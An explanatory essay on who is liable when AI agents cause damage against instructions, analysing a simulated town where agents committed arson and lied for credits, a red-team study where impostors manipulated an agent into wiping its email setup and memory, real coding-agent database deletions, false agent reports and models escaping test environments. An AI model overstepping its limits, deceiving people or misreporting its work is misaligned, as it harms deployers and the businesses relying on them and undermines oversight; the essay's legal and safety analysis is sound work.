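# Who is liable when an AI agent causes damage against its instructions, in simulation and in the real world

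## AI agents, instructions and the basic rules of liability

In 2026, AI agents set fire to buildings in a simulated town that the company Emergence AI ran for a study, although the town's rules forbade arson. In April of that year, an AI agent working on software for PocketOS, a small company that serves car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The fires were confined to the simulation, but the deletion disrupted real businesses. Both cases raise the question of who, if anyone, must pay when an AI agent causes damage that its instructions forbade or that nobody asked for. Few courts have ruled on this question, and most answers come from older rules about careless people and faulty goods.

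### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools, under little human direction at each step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which produce text that a person then decides how to use. An agent's output can take effect before anyone has read it.

The agent works in a loop, and nobody writes its sequence of actions in advance. A person gives it a goal, such as repairing a broken login page. The model, a program trained to produce text, generates a plan that breaks the goal into steps. It then generates a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command. A surrounding program carries out this request, known as a tool call, and returns the result to the model as more text, from which the model generates its next request. Stored notes let the model use information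 from earlier steps. The loop ends when the model's output marks the work as finished or when something else stops it.

In law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Kolt finds an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the case law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But it limits this position to "at present", and some scholars argue that the law should treat a program doing a human agent's job the same way it treats the human.

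### Instructions and technical limits

An instruction is text telling an agent what to do or not to do. The model processes it together with the goal, the files the agent has opened and the results of earlier tool calls, and all of this influences what the model produces next. A prohibition therefore makes a forbidden tool call less likely but not impossible.

A technical limit is a restriction that software enforces regardless of what the agent decides, such as a missing permission or a required human confirmation. It operates between the model's request and the effect in the world. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls this point the execution boundary and holds that enforcement is possible only there. Anthropic likewise states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that written instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the program around the model determines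 what it can do. Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the design of such limits to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of restriction in its simulated town. Agents could vote only at the town hall, and the software blocked any attempt to vote elsewhere. The ban on arson was an instruction that the agents received in three places, including the tool descriptions, but the tool for setting buildings on fire stayed in the catalogue.

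Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared written bans with software restrictions on 200 tasks that tempted a model to use a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the finance chief ordered an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund. When given a written list of permitted tools and a ban on all others, three models still chose a forbidden tool in 4%, 11.5% and 37% of the tasks. When software removed the forbidden tools from view, the rate was necessarily zero. The percentages call for caution because Uppala tested small or older models on tasks designed to make them fail, and required them to choose a tool every time, so they could not decline. An agent free to refuse might do better, but a written ban would still not guarantee compliance.

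Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, explains why it is hard to turn every instruction into a technical limit. Companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while the work they assign changes by the hour, so an agent's access is almost always wider than its task. Kanchi thinks that no large organisation could close this gap completely. That may be right about everyday permissions, but it is a poor reason to leave out a confirmation step before an agent deletes a database, since nobody would have to rewrite that rule for each new task.

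Technical limits also fail to stop some kinds of harm. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents handled separate security incidents and competed for the same scarce slot. Software could block an agent from tampering with the other's incident, but it could not detect when an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident to get the slot first.

### Three ways an act can be unsanctioned

An unsanctioned act is one that an agent's instructions forbade, or that nobody with authority over the agent asked for or approved.

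The clearest case is an agent doing something its instructions prohibit, as in the simulated arson. In a lawsuit over real damage, a written ban would help the defendant by showing some care. But it would also show that the defendant had thought of the danger, and the claimant would want to know why the defendant had relied on the ban alone to prevent it.

An agent can also pursue a permitted goal by means that nobody approved. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that the PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used to test changes. When it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it set about deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that such cases are hard to prevent by instruction because anticipating every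 situation in a task description would be impossibly costly, so every description has gaps.

Finally, an agent may do a task that nobody assigned, such as paying invoices when it should only sort them. Kanchi compares this to an engineer who has access to every system and restarts another team's service without being asked. Nothing blocked the engineer, but the company would still treat the restart as an incident. A dispute about the invoices would probably focus on the agent's access and why a sorting agent could make payments at all.

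One act can fit more than one description. According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, the agent later produced a written list of the safety rules it had violated, which would make the deletion a broken prohibition too. (A model's explanation after the event is generated text like any other, and weak evidence of what led to the act.)

### Three settings

The same act has different legal consequences depending on what the agent's tools can reach.

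Agents in a sealed simulation cannot change anything outside it. The simulated town was not fully sealed, because its agents received live weather and news and had restricted internet access, and Akkil and colleagues say that it is not a sandbox. But the buildings that burned existed only in the simulation. The fires injured no one and damaged no real property, so there is nobody to compensate for them, although they may still be evidence of what similar agents could do elsewhere.

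A test connected to real systems can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. Kanchi cites two disclosures from July 2026. Anthropic reported that, during cybersecurity tests, its models had compromised three outside organisations after gaining access to real systems they had been told they could not reach. OpenAI reported that models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Liability depends on whether the test was actually connected to real systems, whatever the testers believed.

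The PocketOS deletion happened in ordinary use, where a business or a private person gives an agent real work and real access, usually under contracts with the companies that supplied it.

### Who might have to pay

Several parties stand between a model and the damage:

> developer (trains the model) → application maker (builds a product on it) → deployer (puts the agent to work and gives it access) → user (sets the task) → the agent's act, on an infrastructure provider's systems → victim

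In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic was the developer of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which ran inside the coding tool Cursor. The company behind Cursor was the application maker, and Railway, which hosted the database, was the infrastructure provider. PocketOS was the deployer and, like its customers, a victim. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that affected both.

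The application maker deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the list of actions it gives an agent can bring out conduct that later looks like a fault in another company's model. In another of Kanchi's simulations, two agents prepared competing software releases, and each had permission to cancel the other's jobs, though neither was assigned to do so. When the application did not list sabotage among the available actions, none of three models tried it, even though they had the necessary tool. When the application listed sabotage and stated the payoff, and the agents were rewarded for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed it in all 52 runs. The choice of model also mattered, since two newer Claude models never did so in 100 runs under the same conditions.

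### The basic rules, with a delivery van

Suppose a bakery's driver is delivering a cake in the company van, looks down at a phone, and crashes into a café. This accident involves most of the ideas that lawyers apply to AI agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the American rules on civil wrongs, or torts. For England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* applies similar rules to AI. This legal statement, which has been final since July 2026, covers unintentional harm and does not bind courts.

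*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The café must show that the driver owed it a duty of care and broke that duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. With an AI agent, the careless person might be a deployer who gave the agent access it didn't need or an application maker who left out a confirmation step.

*Causation* has two parts. First, the café must show that the damage would not have happened but for the driver's carelessness. If the brakes had failed and the van would have hit the café anyway, looking at the phone did not cause the crash in this sense. Second, the link between the carelessness and the damage must be direct enough for a court to hold the driver responsible. The "but for" test can fail when several parties contribute to one harm, and English courts may then ask whether each made a material contribution. Bishop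 and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, describe the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and one run by an AI system, whose discharges push a river's pollution over a threshold only when combined.

*Foreseeability* is whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. A smashed café front is an obvious result of careless driving, but if the noise made a customer miss a phone call and lose a job offer, the driver would probably owe nothing for the lost job. This rule is harder to apply to AI agents because, as Herbosch observes in *Liability for AI Agents*, neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what the technology will do. But a claimant need not show that anyone could predict the exact command, and it is now well documented that agents exceed their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*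 (2026) turned real cases of this into a test for agents. In the results, given in *DelegationBench* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs on 286 tasks drawn from 44 cases. A defendant can still argue that a particular sort of damage was unforeseeable, but it is now much harder to argue that nobody could have known that agents overstep.

*Pure economic loss* is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. A florist suffers it if the police close its street and it loses a day's sales. Courts often refuse to award compensation for such losses outside a contract. AI agents that work only with software can cause a great deal of pure economic loss.

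*Vicarious liability* is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to that person. The bakery must normally pay if its driver crashes during a delivery, even if it chose and trained the driver well, but not if the crash happens on a private trip outside the job. The taskforce's view is that this rule does not cover an AI agent's own acts. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that this is because the agent is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an agent carelessly.

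*Strict liability* is liability without proof that anyone was careless, as under a law that made van owners pay for every crash, however good the driving. The most familiar form is *product liability*. If the van left the factory with defective brakes and they caused the crash, the café can claim from the commercial seller without proving negligence. Whether an AI agent counts as a product is less clear. Gabison and Xian note that software resembles both goods and services, and that harm from services is usually judged under negligence rules. Whittaker reports that England's product liability rules currently cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot.

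*Contractual liability* comes from a broken promise. The couple waiting for the cake can claim because the bakery agreed to deliver it, but the agreement may limit them to a refund. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that contracts will remain the main way of dividing AI risk among developers, application makers and business customers. The café has no contract, so it has to rely on tort, as does an outside company that an agent breaks into.

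*Comparative fault* divides a loss among the parties, including the victim, according to their share of the blame. If the café had put its tables in the road, a court could reduce its compensation. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin write that in AI cases the outcome is likely to depend on whether the victim was a business and how thoroughly it checked the system's output. A defendant who pays may recover part of the money from others at fault, as the bakery might from the maker of bad brakes.

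It is still uncertain how far up the supply chain liability reaches. Whittaker reports that developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. Citing the same statement, the law firm Pinsent Masons says that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without that input. Both points can apply to a coding agent built on a general-purpose model, because it can also act without human input.

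### Civil liability, criminal guilt and moral blame

All these rules belong to civil law, where an injured party seeks compensation. American courts sometimes add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but the usual aim is to restore what the victim lost. In a criminal case over the same crash, the state would prosecute the driver and would need stronger proof, and the driver could be fined or imprisoned. Many crimes also require a guilty state of mind, which a claim for negligence does not.

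Moral blame is also separate from liability. The bakery may have to pay even though it did nothing wrong, and a driver who stares at a phone for a whole trip without hitting anyone deserves blame but owes no compensation. A court can therefore order a company to pay for damage an agent causes without deciding whether the agent intended anything or whether a machine can be at fault.

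## The simulated town where AI agents committed arson

Emergence AI built its simulated town to study how AI agents behave when they run for weeks instead of minutes. The fires there destroyed nothing real, but they bear on liability because the agents used a destructive tool that their instructions prohibited. A company that later faces a claim over real damage may have to explain why it ignored that result.

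### How the town worked

Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The towns had the same roles, rules, starting resources and tools, and differed only in the models used. Four towns ran on a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

Every agent had a job, such as resource strategist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving about, talking, publishing, trading and voting. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and recharging cost credits. An agent whose energy reached zero died, which ended its part in the simulation. Agents began with three credits and could get more by asking for gifts, stealing, or presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on grants.

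The designers say they included stealing, punching and arson among the agents' tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas". According to Akkil and colleagues, the agents were told of the bans on these acts in three places: the town's constitution, notes in the main prompt (the text each agent received at the start of every turn) and the descriptions of the tools. In the texts they print, however, only the description of the arson tool bans arson. The constitution's five original articles do not mention it, and the notes in the prompt cover only violence and theft. The tool description calls arson an extreme criminal act and then adds: "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

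This prohibition is odd because it also describes when burning a building would be in character for the agent. The instructions on violence were also mixed. Each agent had a level of "influence" to maintain, and the prompt's list of ways to restore it included punching and intimidating others, followed by a warning that physical violence was criminal.

These details complicate the case for blaming a model's developer. The designers forbade the fires, but they also gave the agents the means to set them and suggested a motive. In a real dispute, the comparable party would be the application maker, which writes the list of tools and much of the prompt. Kanchi's simulation of competing software releases supports the same point, since the agents there sabotaged each other only when the application listed sabotage as an option.

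### What the agents did

Akkil and colleagues give the crime counts below in a blog post about the study. Their longer paper gives the deception figures and defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 4 |
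| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

The low count in the GPT-5-mini town is not evidence of good behaviour, because its agents failed to do even what they needed to survive. In the Grok town, trouble began within hours, when one agent punched another and the second hit back immediately. A little over an hour later, a third agent robbed one of them.

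For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues break the violations down by agent:

| Agent | Model | Violence | Theft | Arson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
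| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of these 237 violations, or 91%. Akkil and colleagues do not explain why the total of 237 differs from the 352 crimes in the blog post. Their AI classifier counted 600 in the same logs, partly because it included attempts and mere mentions of crimes. The number of arsons Flora committed is also uncertain, because the breakdown gives 28 but the paper elsewhere gives 56, which is more than the breakdown's total of arsons for the whole town. On any of these counts, agents broke the rules hundreds of times, but a lawyer who wanted to rely on the study would have to check the logs, which Akkil and colleagues have released.

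The choice of model does not fully explain how often agents broke the rules. Anchor ran on Gemini, like Flora and Mira, and was instructed in its role description to manufacture conflict, but it committed only three violations. Kade, a Claude agent, committed none in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned Kade's home and the public library twice each, and Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Grok agents broke the rules less often in the mixed town, in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% when they lived only with other Grok agents.

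Crime in the mixed town levelled off in the second week. The paper suggests that the behaviour may have run its course or that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the blog post gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

The Claude town had no crimes but had more verified deceptions than any other town. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases against the ledger. They set aside 11 more, in which agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments on one another. These figures overstate the number of separate incidents. A plea sent to five agents counts as five cases, and all 29 cases came from about six episodes.

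For an agent that handles money, a false plea that persuades somebody to pay is a more likely source of real-world liability claims than arson. It is also harder to prevent with a technical limit, because a designer can remove the arson tool, but any agent that can send messages can lie. A deployer who looked only at the crime count would have missed this risk and picked the Claude town as the safe one.

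Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that their published figures describe one representative run per town. They ran each version several times, and the broad outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied. They also acknowledge that they used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and the same ten characters throughout. They say they make no causal claims about the models, but in defining the crime count they attribute a high count under identical rules to the model and not to its surroundings. The Grok results contradict that, because the same model under the same rules behaved very differently when placed among different agents.

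### A contained experiment with real tools

In the simulated town, a successful theft only changed a number in a database. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested six agents with real tools. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, chat, files and the command line. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal computer. Inside it, the researchers set almost no technical limits, so an agent could run commands, install software and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

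One of them emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then pressed it to delete the message. She was not Ash's owner. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked. The reset wiped the email set-up on Ash's machine, and the owner had to reinstall it. The secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

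In another test, a researcher changed the display name on a chat account to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the change in the channel where the two had already been talking, but in a new private channel it accepted the false name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules kept in an online document, and later added a list of banned people to it. Ash then removed those people from the chat server.

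Some attacks failed. Agents refused to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored messages, and one rejected more than a dozen variations on a fake system command. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, so they did not estimate how often such failures occur.

Nobody asked Flora to burn anything. Ash did what people asked, but they had no authority over it, so its acts were also unsanctioned. The difference would matter in court, because whoever made the requests to Ash would be an obvious human wrongdoer. Liability had no practical importance in the experiment, since the people involved had agreed to take part.

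Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault for the lost email account: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, and the company whose training left the model open to such pressure. They don't say which one was responsible, and conclude that under current designs responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable.

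That is too pessimistic about this episode, because a court could divide the loss between more than one person. Outside an experiment, the person who twice approved the reset would be easy to blame. The owner could also bear part of the loss, having connected an email account to an agent that could wipe the set-up but could not delete an individual message. It is doubtful whether the makers of OpenClaw or the developer of the model would bear any of it. Shapira and colleagues mention that legal scholars have proposed making such companies pay through product liability or through unjust enrichment, under which a company hands over profits it made unfairly at other people's expense.

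They also recommend that builders and deployers state what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures it will not prevent. This advice is sensible but legally risky, because a written list of those failures is also a record of what the company knew.

### What a burned virtual building is in law

A burned building in Emergence AI's town normally gives nobody a legal claim. The building was data in a simulation, and the fire worked as the designers had planned, burning for four hours and keeping everyone out. The agents that lost their homes are not legal persons, so they cannot own property or sue. Emergence AI could hardly complain about fires that it had built a tool to start and that gave it the data it wanted. Negligence requires an injury that the law recognises, and the fires caused none.

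Some descriptions of the study blur this point. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the events as an "AI Incident", the category for harm that has already occurred, on the ground that they harmed "virtual communities and property". ("Self-deletion" refers to an agent named Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.) An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. The label may help sort reports, but it would not help anyone recover money.

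English criminal law leads to the same result for virtual fires. Arson is a form of criminal damage, and the Court of Appeal noted in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026) that the Criminal Damage Act 1971 defines property as tangible. Destroying data can be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but only if it involves interfering with a real computer system without permission. The agents in the town had a tool for setting fires and used it as the software allowed.

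The position changes when a real person has something to lose inside the virtual world. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court decided a case about *RuneScape*, an online fantasy game in which players collect equipment and money. Two youths had used violence and threats to make a 13-year-old boy transfer a virtual amulet and mask. The defence argued that these objects had no physical existence or economic value. According to Claims Journal's *Online Game Theft Earns Real-World Conviction* (2012), the court replied that they had value to the boy because of the time and energy he had spent winning them. It upheld the theft conviction and ordered the offender to do 144 hours of community service.

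*Dutch Supreme Court 2012* points out that *RuneScape*'s producer still owned the amulet and mask and lost nothing. The Dutch judges considered that irrelevant, because for the purposes of theft an object can belong to someone who merely possesses it. The article adds that the game's rules do not allow stealing and that its design is meant to prevent it. In Emergence AI's town, by contrast, the designers had made theft an available move. When a game lets rivals take a player's amulet, the player has probably suffered only a loss within the game.

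*Lakeman* also concerned *RuneScape*. Prosecutors say that an employee of Jagex, the company behind the game, broke into 68 players' accounts and took about 705 billion gold pieces, worth £543,123 in unofficial sales. The trial judge ruled that nobody could steal the gold, partly because its supply was unlimited. The Court of Appeal disagreed in January 2026. It reasoned that a paper clip is property even though a factory can make any number of identical ones, and that a player who spends or transfers gold no longer has it. Jagex's ban on sales for real money did not matter, because people bought and sold the gold anyway. The UK Supreme Court has since refused permission to appeal, according to the law firm Wiggin's *From loot to litigation*.

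The ruling concerns the crime of theft, and a thing can be property for that purpose without giving its holder a civil claim. The judges added that the gold met the usual tests for property in civil law, but Mishcon de Reya's *Is virtual currency real property?* (2026) describes these remarks as non-binding. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 also allows a thing to be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal right against somebody, and leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify. Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026) notes that *Lakeman* is the first reported decision on in-game assets since Parliament passed the Act.

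Suppose a player asks an AI agent to tidy up a game account, and the agent breaks into a stranger's account and destroys a valuable collection. After these developments, the agent's deployer could not simply answer that the collection was imaginary. The stranger would still have to show who was careless and what the items were worth, and find a legal claim that covers careless destruction of something intangible. A claim against the game company would be weaker, because Jagex's terms allow it to delete virtual currency at any time and it does not compensate players who lose currency to fraud within the game.

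A contract can also turn simulated damage into a real loss. If a city paid a company to run a month-long evacuation simulation and an agent wrecked it in the first week, the city could claim that it had not received what it paid for, without having to prove that anyone owned the virtual buildings. The remedy would depend on the contract, which might limit the city to a refund or a new run.

Finally, agents in a simulation may affect something outside it. The blog post reports that some of Emergence AI's agents recognised that other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with them in ways the designers had not anticipated. Akkil and colleagues report no outside harm, but the agents in *Agents of Chaos* came closer to causing it. One of them, Ash, published a post that named six researchers without their consent. Later, on an impostor's instructions, it emailed its contacts an urgent warning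 that a man was trying to harm people. The researchers had invented the man, but a real person in his place might have been able to sue for defamation, even though the emails came from an isolated machine.

### Simulated misconduct as a warning

Simulated misconduct matters in law chiefly because it can be evidence that somebody was warned. A defendant in a negligence case may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A published simulation makes that argument less convincing.

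A property company might let an agent manage a block of flats and tell it in writing never to switch off the fire alarms, but leave the switch among its tools. If the agent turned the alarms off to stop a stream of false alerts and a tenant was injured in a fire, the tenant's lawyer could show that researchers had already recorded agents using destructive tools despite written warnings. The lawyer could add that the same researchers, Akkil and colleagues, recommend that software check the conditions for each tool call and block any call that fails them, whatever reasons the agent gives. Because both the danger and a cheap precaution had been published, the company would struggle to justify relying on an instruction in the prompt.

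The town's value as evidence that the harm was foreseeable would depend largely on how generally the court described that harm. The town is good evidence if the harm is "an agent uses a dangerous tool that its instructions forbid", but weak evidence if it is "a building-management agent disables a fire alarm", and the company would argue for this narrower description. The tenant need not show that anyone could foresee the exact sequence of events, but a description broad enough to cover every mistake by every agent would make the foreseeability requirement meaningless.

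It also matters who the defendant is. Emergence AI knew what had happened in its simulated town. A developer whose model took part, or an application maker that sells agents, could reasonably be expected to follow such research. A bakery that buys a ready-made ordering assistant could not be expected to do so, and a court would be more likely to ask whether the seller had warned the bakery.

An agent's behavior while it is running can also serve as a warning. Flora burned three buildings on the fourth day and 12 on the twelfth. It made sense to keep watching in a simulation, but a deployer who saw a real agent start the first three fires and left it running would be in a much worse legal position on the twelfth day than on the fourth, whatever anyone had published beforehand.

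Defendants have a serious objection that the agents may have been playing a game. The arson tool's description referred to "your character", and the prompt placed each agent in an invented civilisation and urged it to act. A model trained on a lot of fiction might produce a villain when the text calls for one, and that would not be a warning that it would cause harm in the real world. The all-Claude town partly answers this objection, since its agents received the same text and burned nothing. This shows that the game did not make arson inevitable, but not that the Gemini agents would burn anything outside a game.

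A better reply is that a model could also treat real work as a game. If it behaves differently when its surroundings look like a game, a deployer needs some assurance that real work will never look like one to it. Test environments are built to resemble real systems, and agents often see both only as text. The objection therefore makes the town a weaker guide to how often agents will do harm, but companies still have a reason to use technical limits wherever a mistake would do serious damage.

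The results also may not transfer well to other models and other work. The four models were cheaper versions, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Few real agents have to earn credits to survive or live alongside an agent that repeatedly commits arson. A defendant could fairly say that one run of an older model under those conditions proves little about a new model that sorts invoices. But the same reasoning weakens clean results. Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but three when they lived with agents running on other models. A developer that cited a crime-free simulation in its defense would therefore still be asked whether the simulation resembled the customer's business. Akkil and colleagues make a similar point about safety certificates, which usually rest on tests of one model in isolation.

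The results of *Agents of Chaos* transfer more easily to real deployments in one respect, because its agents used ordinary email, files and commands. But twenty specialists were trying to break them, and the software was at an early stage. These limitations may not matter much for foreseeability, since one documented case can be enough to show that a danger is real. How often the danger occurs affects how much a reasonable company should spend on preventing it. A confirmation step before an agent wipes an email account costs so little that it would be justified even if such failures were rare.

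A developer has stronger notice of a risk when it appears in the developer's own tests of its models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended bounds of a test and compromised three outside organisations. Anthropic both made the models and received the warning, and the victims were real. It could not plausibly claim after July that such an incident was unforeseeable, although a claimant would still have to show that a later incident was of the same kind and that Anthropic had failed to take reasonable precautions. California uses earlier test incidents in a similar way in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

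Using test results this way means that a developer that tests widely and publishes its findings also produces evidence for future claimants. A developer that avoids testing has less to disclose, but it can still be liable. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company in its position would have known, so other people's published results count against it, and a court could treat the failure to test as careless in itself.

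## Company databases deleted by coding agents

Car-rental firms that had never dealt with an AI company were in trouble by the morning after the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. Most of the companies involved had contracts with one another, and those contracts would govern much of any dispute over the damage.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It is one side of a possible dispute, but Railway, which hosted the database, confirms the central facts.

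On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026, the agent responded to the login mismatch in PocketOS's staging environment by trying to delete a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway. Deleting it required an access token, which a program uses in place of a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for destructive commands. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this.

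The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and Railway's software deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that anyone who deleted a volume by hand in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API had no such delay. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest other copy that PocketOS could find was three months old.

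On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored its service from the old backup, which lacked three months of reservations and new accounts. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

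Railway still had the data in separate "disaster backups" at another site, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, used them to restore the database within an hour on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. The same article reports that a three-month gap remained. That was probably the situation before the restoration, because Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

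The repair took one hour but did not begin for two days. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the request. If Railway could have restored the data on Friday night, an ordinary support failure caused much of Saturday's disruption. Someone claiming for that part of the loss would not need to prove anything about AI.

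### What the companies said afterwards

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to cover its API. It also promised to make clearer what each token could access. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already choose tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

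This reply only partly answers Crane's complaint. As Abdelwahab describes them, the three kinds of token differ in where they work but not in what they can do there. So a narrower token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's database.

Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive found no public statement from Anthropic or Cursor's maker. Live Science had asked Anthropic for comment and was waiting for an answer when it published *I violated every principle I was given*.

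### The agent's written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted some of its safety rules and listed the ways it had broken them. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this as proof that the agent knew the rules and ignored them.

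The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, since the model generated it after the event like any other text. The conversation already contained the deletion, and Crane's question implied that something had gone wrong, so an apology listing broken rules was likely whatever the cause. Live Science adds that agents can produce text that placates the user, and Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

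The agent's statement that it guessed would matter most in a dispute, because it would make the deletion a mistake about which system the command affected, but the confession alone cannot prove it. The logs would be more useful, since they should show which files the agent opened and what text the model generated before it sent the command. If the model wrote before the deletion that the volume belonged to staging, that would be much better evidence than the same claim made afterwards.

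The agent may also have overstated its breach in the confession. The rule it quoted bans destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a command in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent applied the rule anyway because it considered deleting a database worse. The deletion was unauthorized regardless, since nobody had asked for it, but the rule's wording matters if PocketOS wants to argue that it took care by giving the agent explicit rules against such acts.

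Nor does the confession concede anything on behalf of Anthropic or Cursor's maker, since no employee of either company wrote or approved it.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit, a platform for building software with AI, had a similar incident nine months earlier. Its customer Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent not to touch anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. It then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but he tried it and got the data back.

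The breach of instructions is clearer here than at PocketOS, because an order to touch nothing forbids every kind of command. Lemkin could also have chosen a defendant more easily, since Replit supplied both the agent and the platform it worked on. But his contract might not have helped him, because ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which customers use Replit entirely at their own risk.

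The agent's false statement that the database could not be restored could matter as much as the deletion. Victims generally have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. If Lemkin had believed the agent and paid people to rebuild the database by hand, Replit would have struggled to argue that he should have tried the restore button. PocketOS had a similar problem because the deletion made its backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

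Vanlightly describes another case in which the agent's report was wrong. A user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs on the command line, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed and destroyed the files one by one while trying to move them. It then reported that this stage of the job was complete. A deployer who relies on an agent's account of its work may learn of the damage too late to limit it.

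### What the contracts leave to claim

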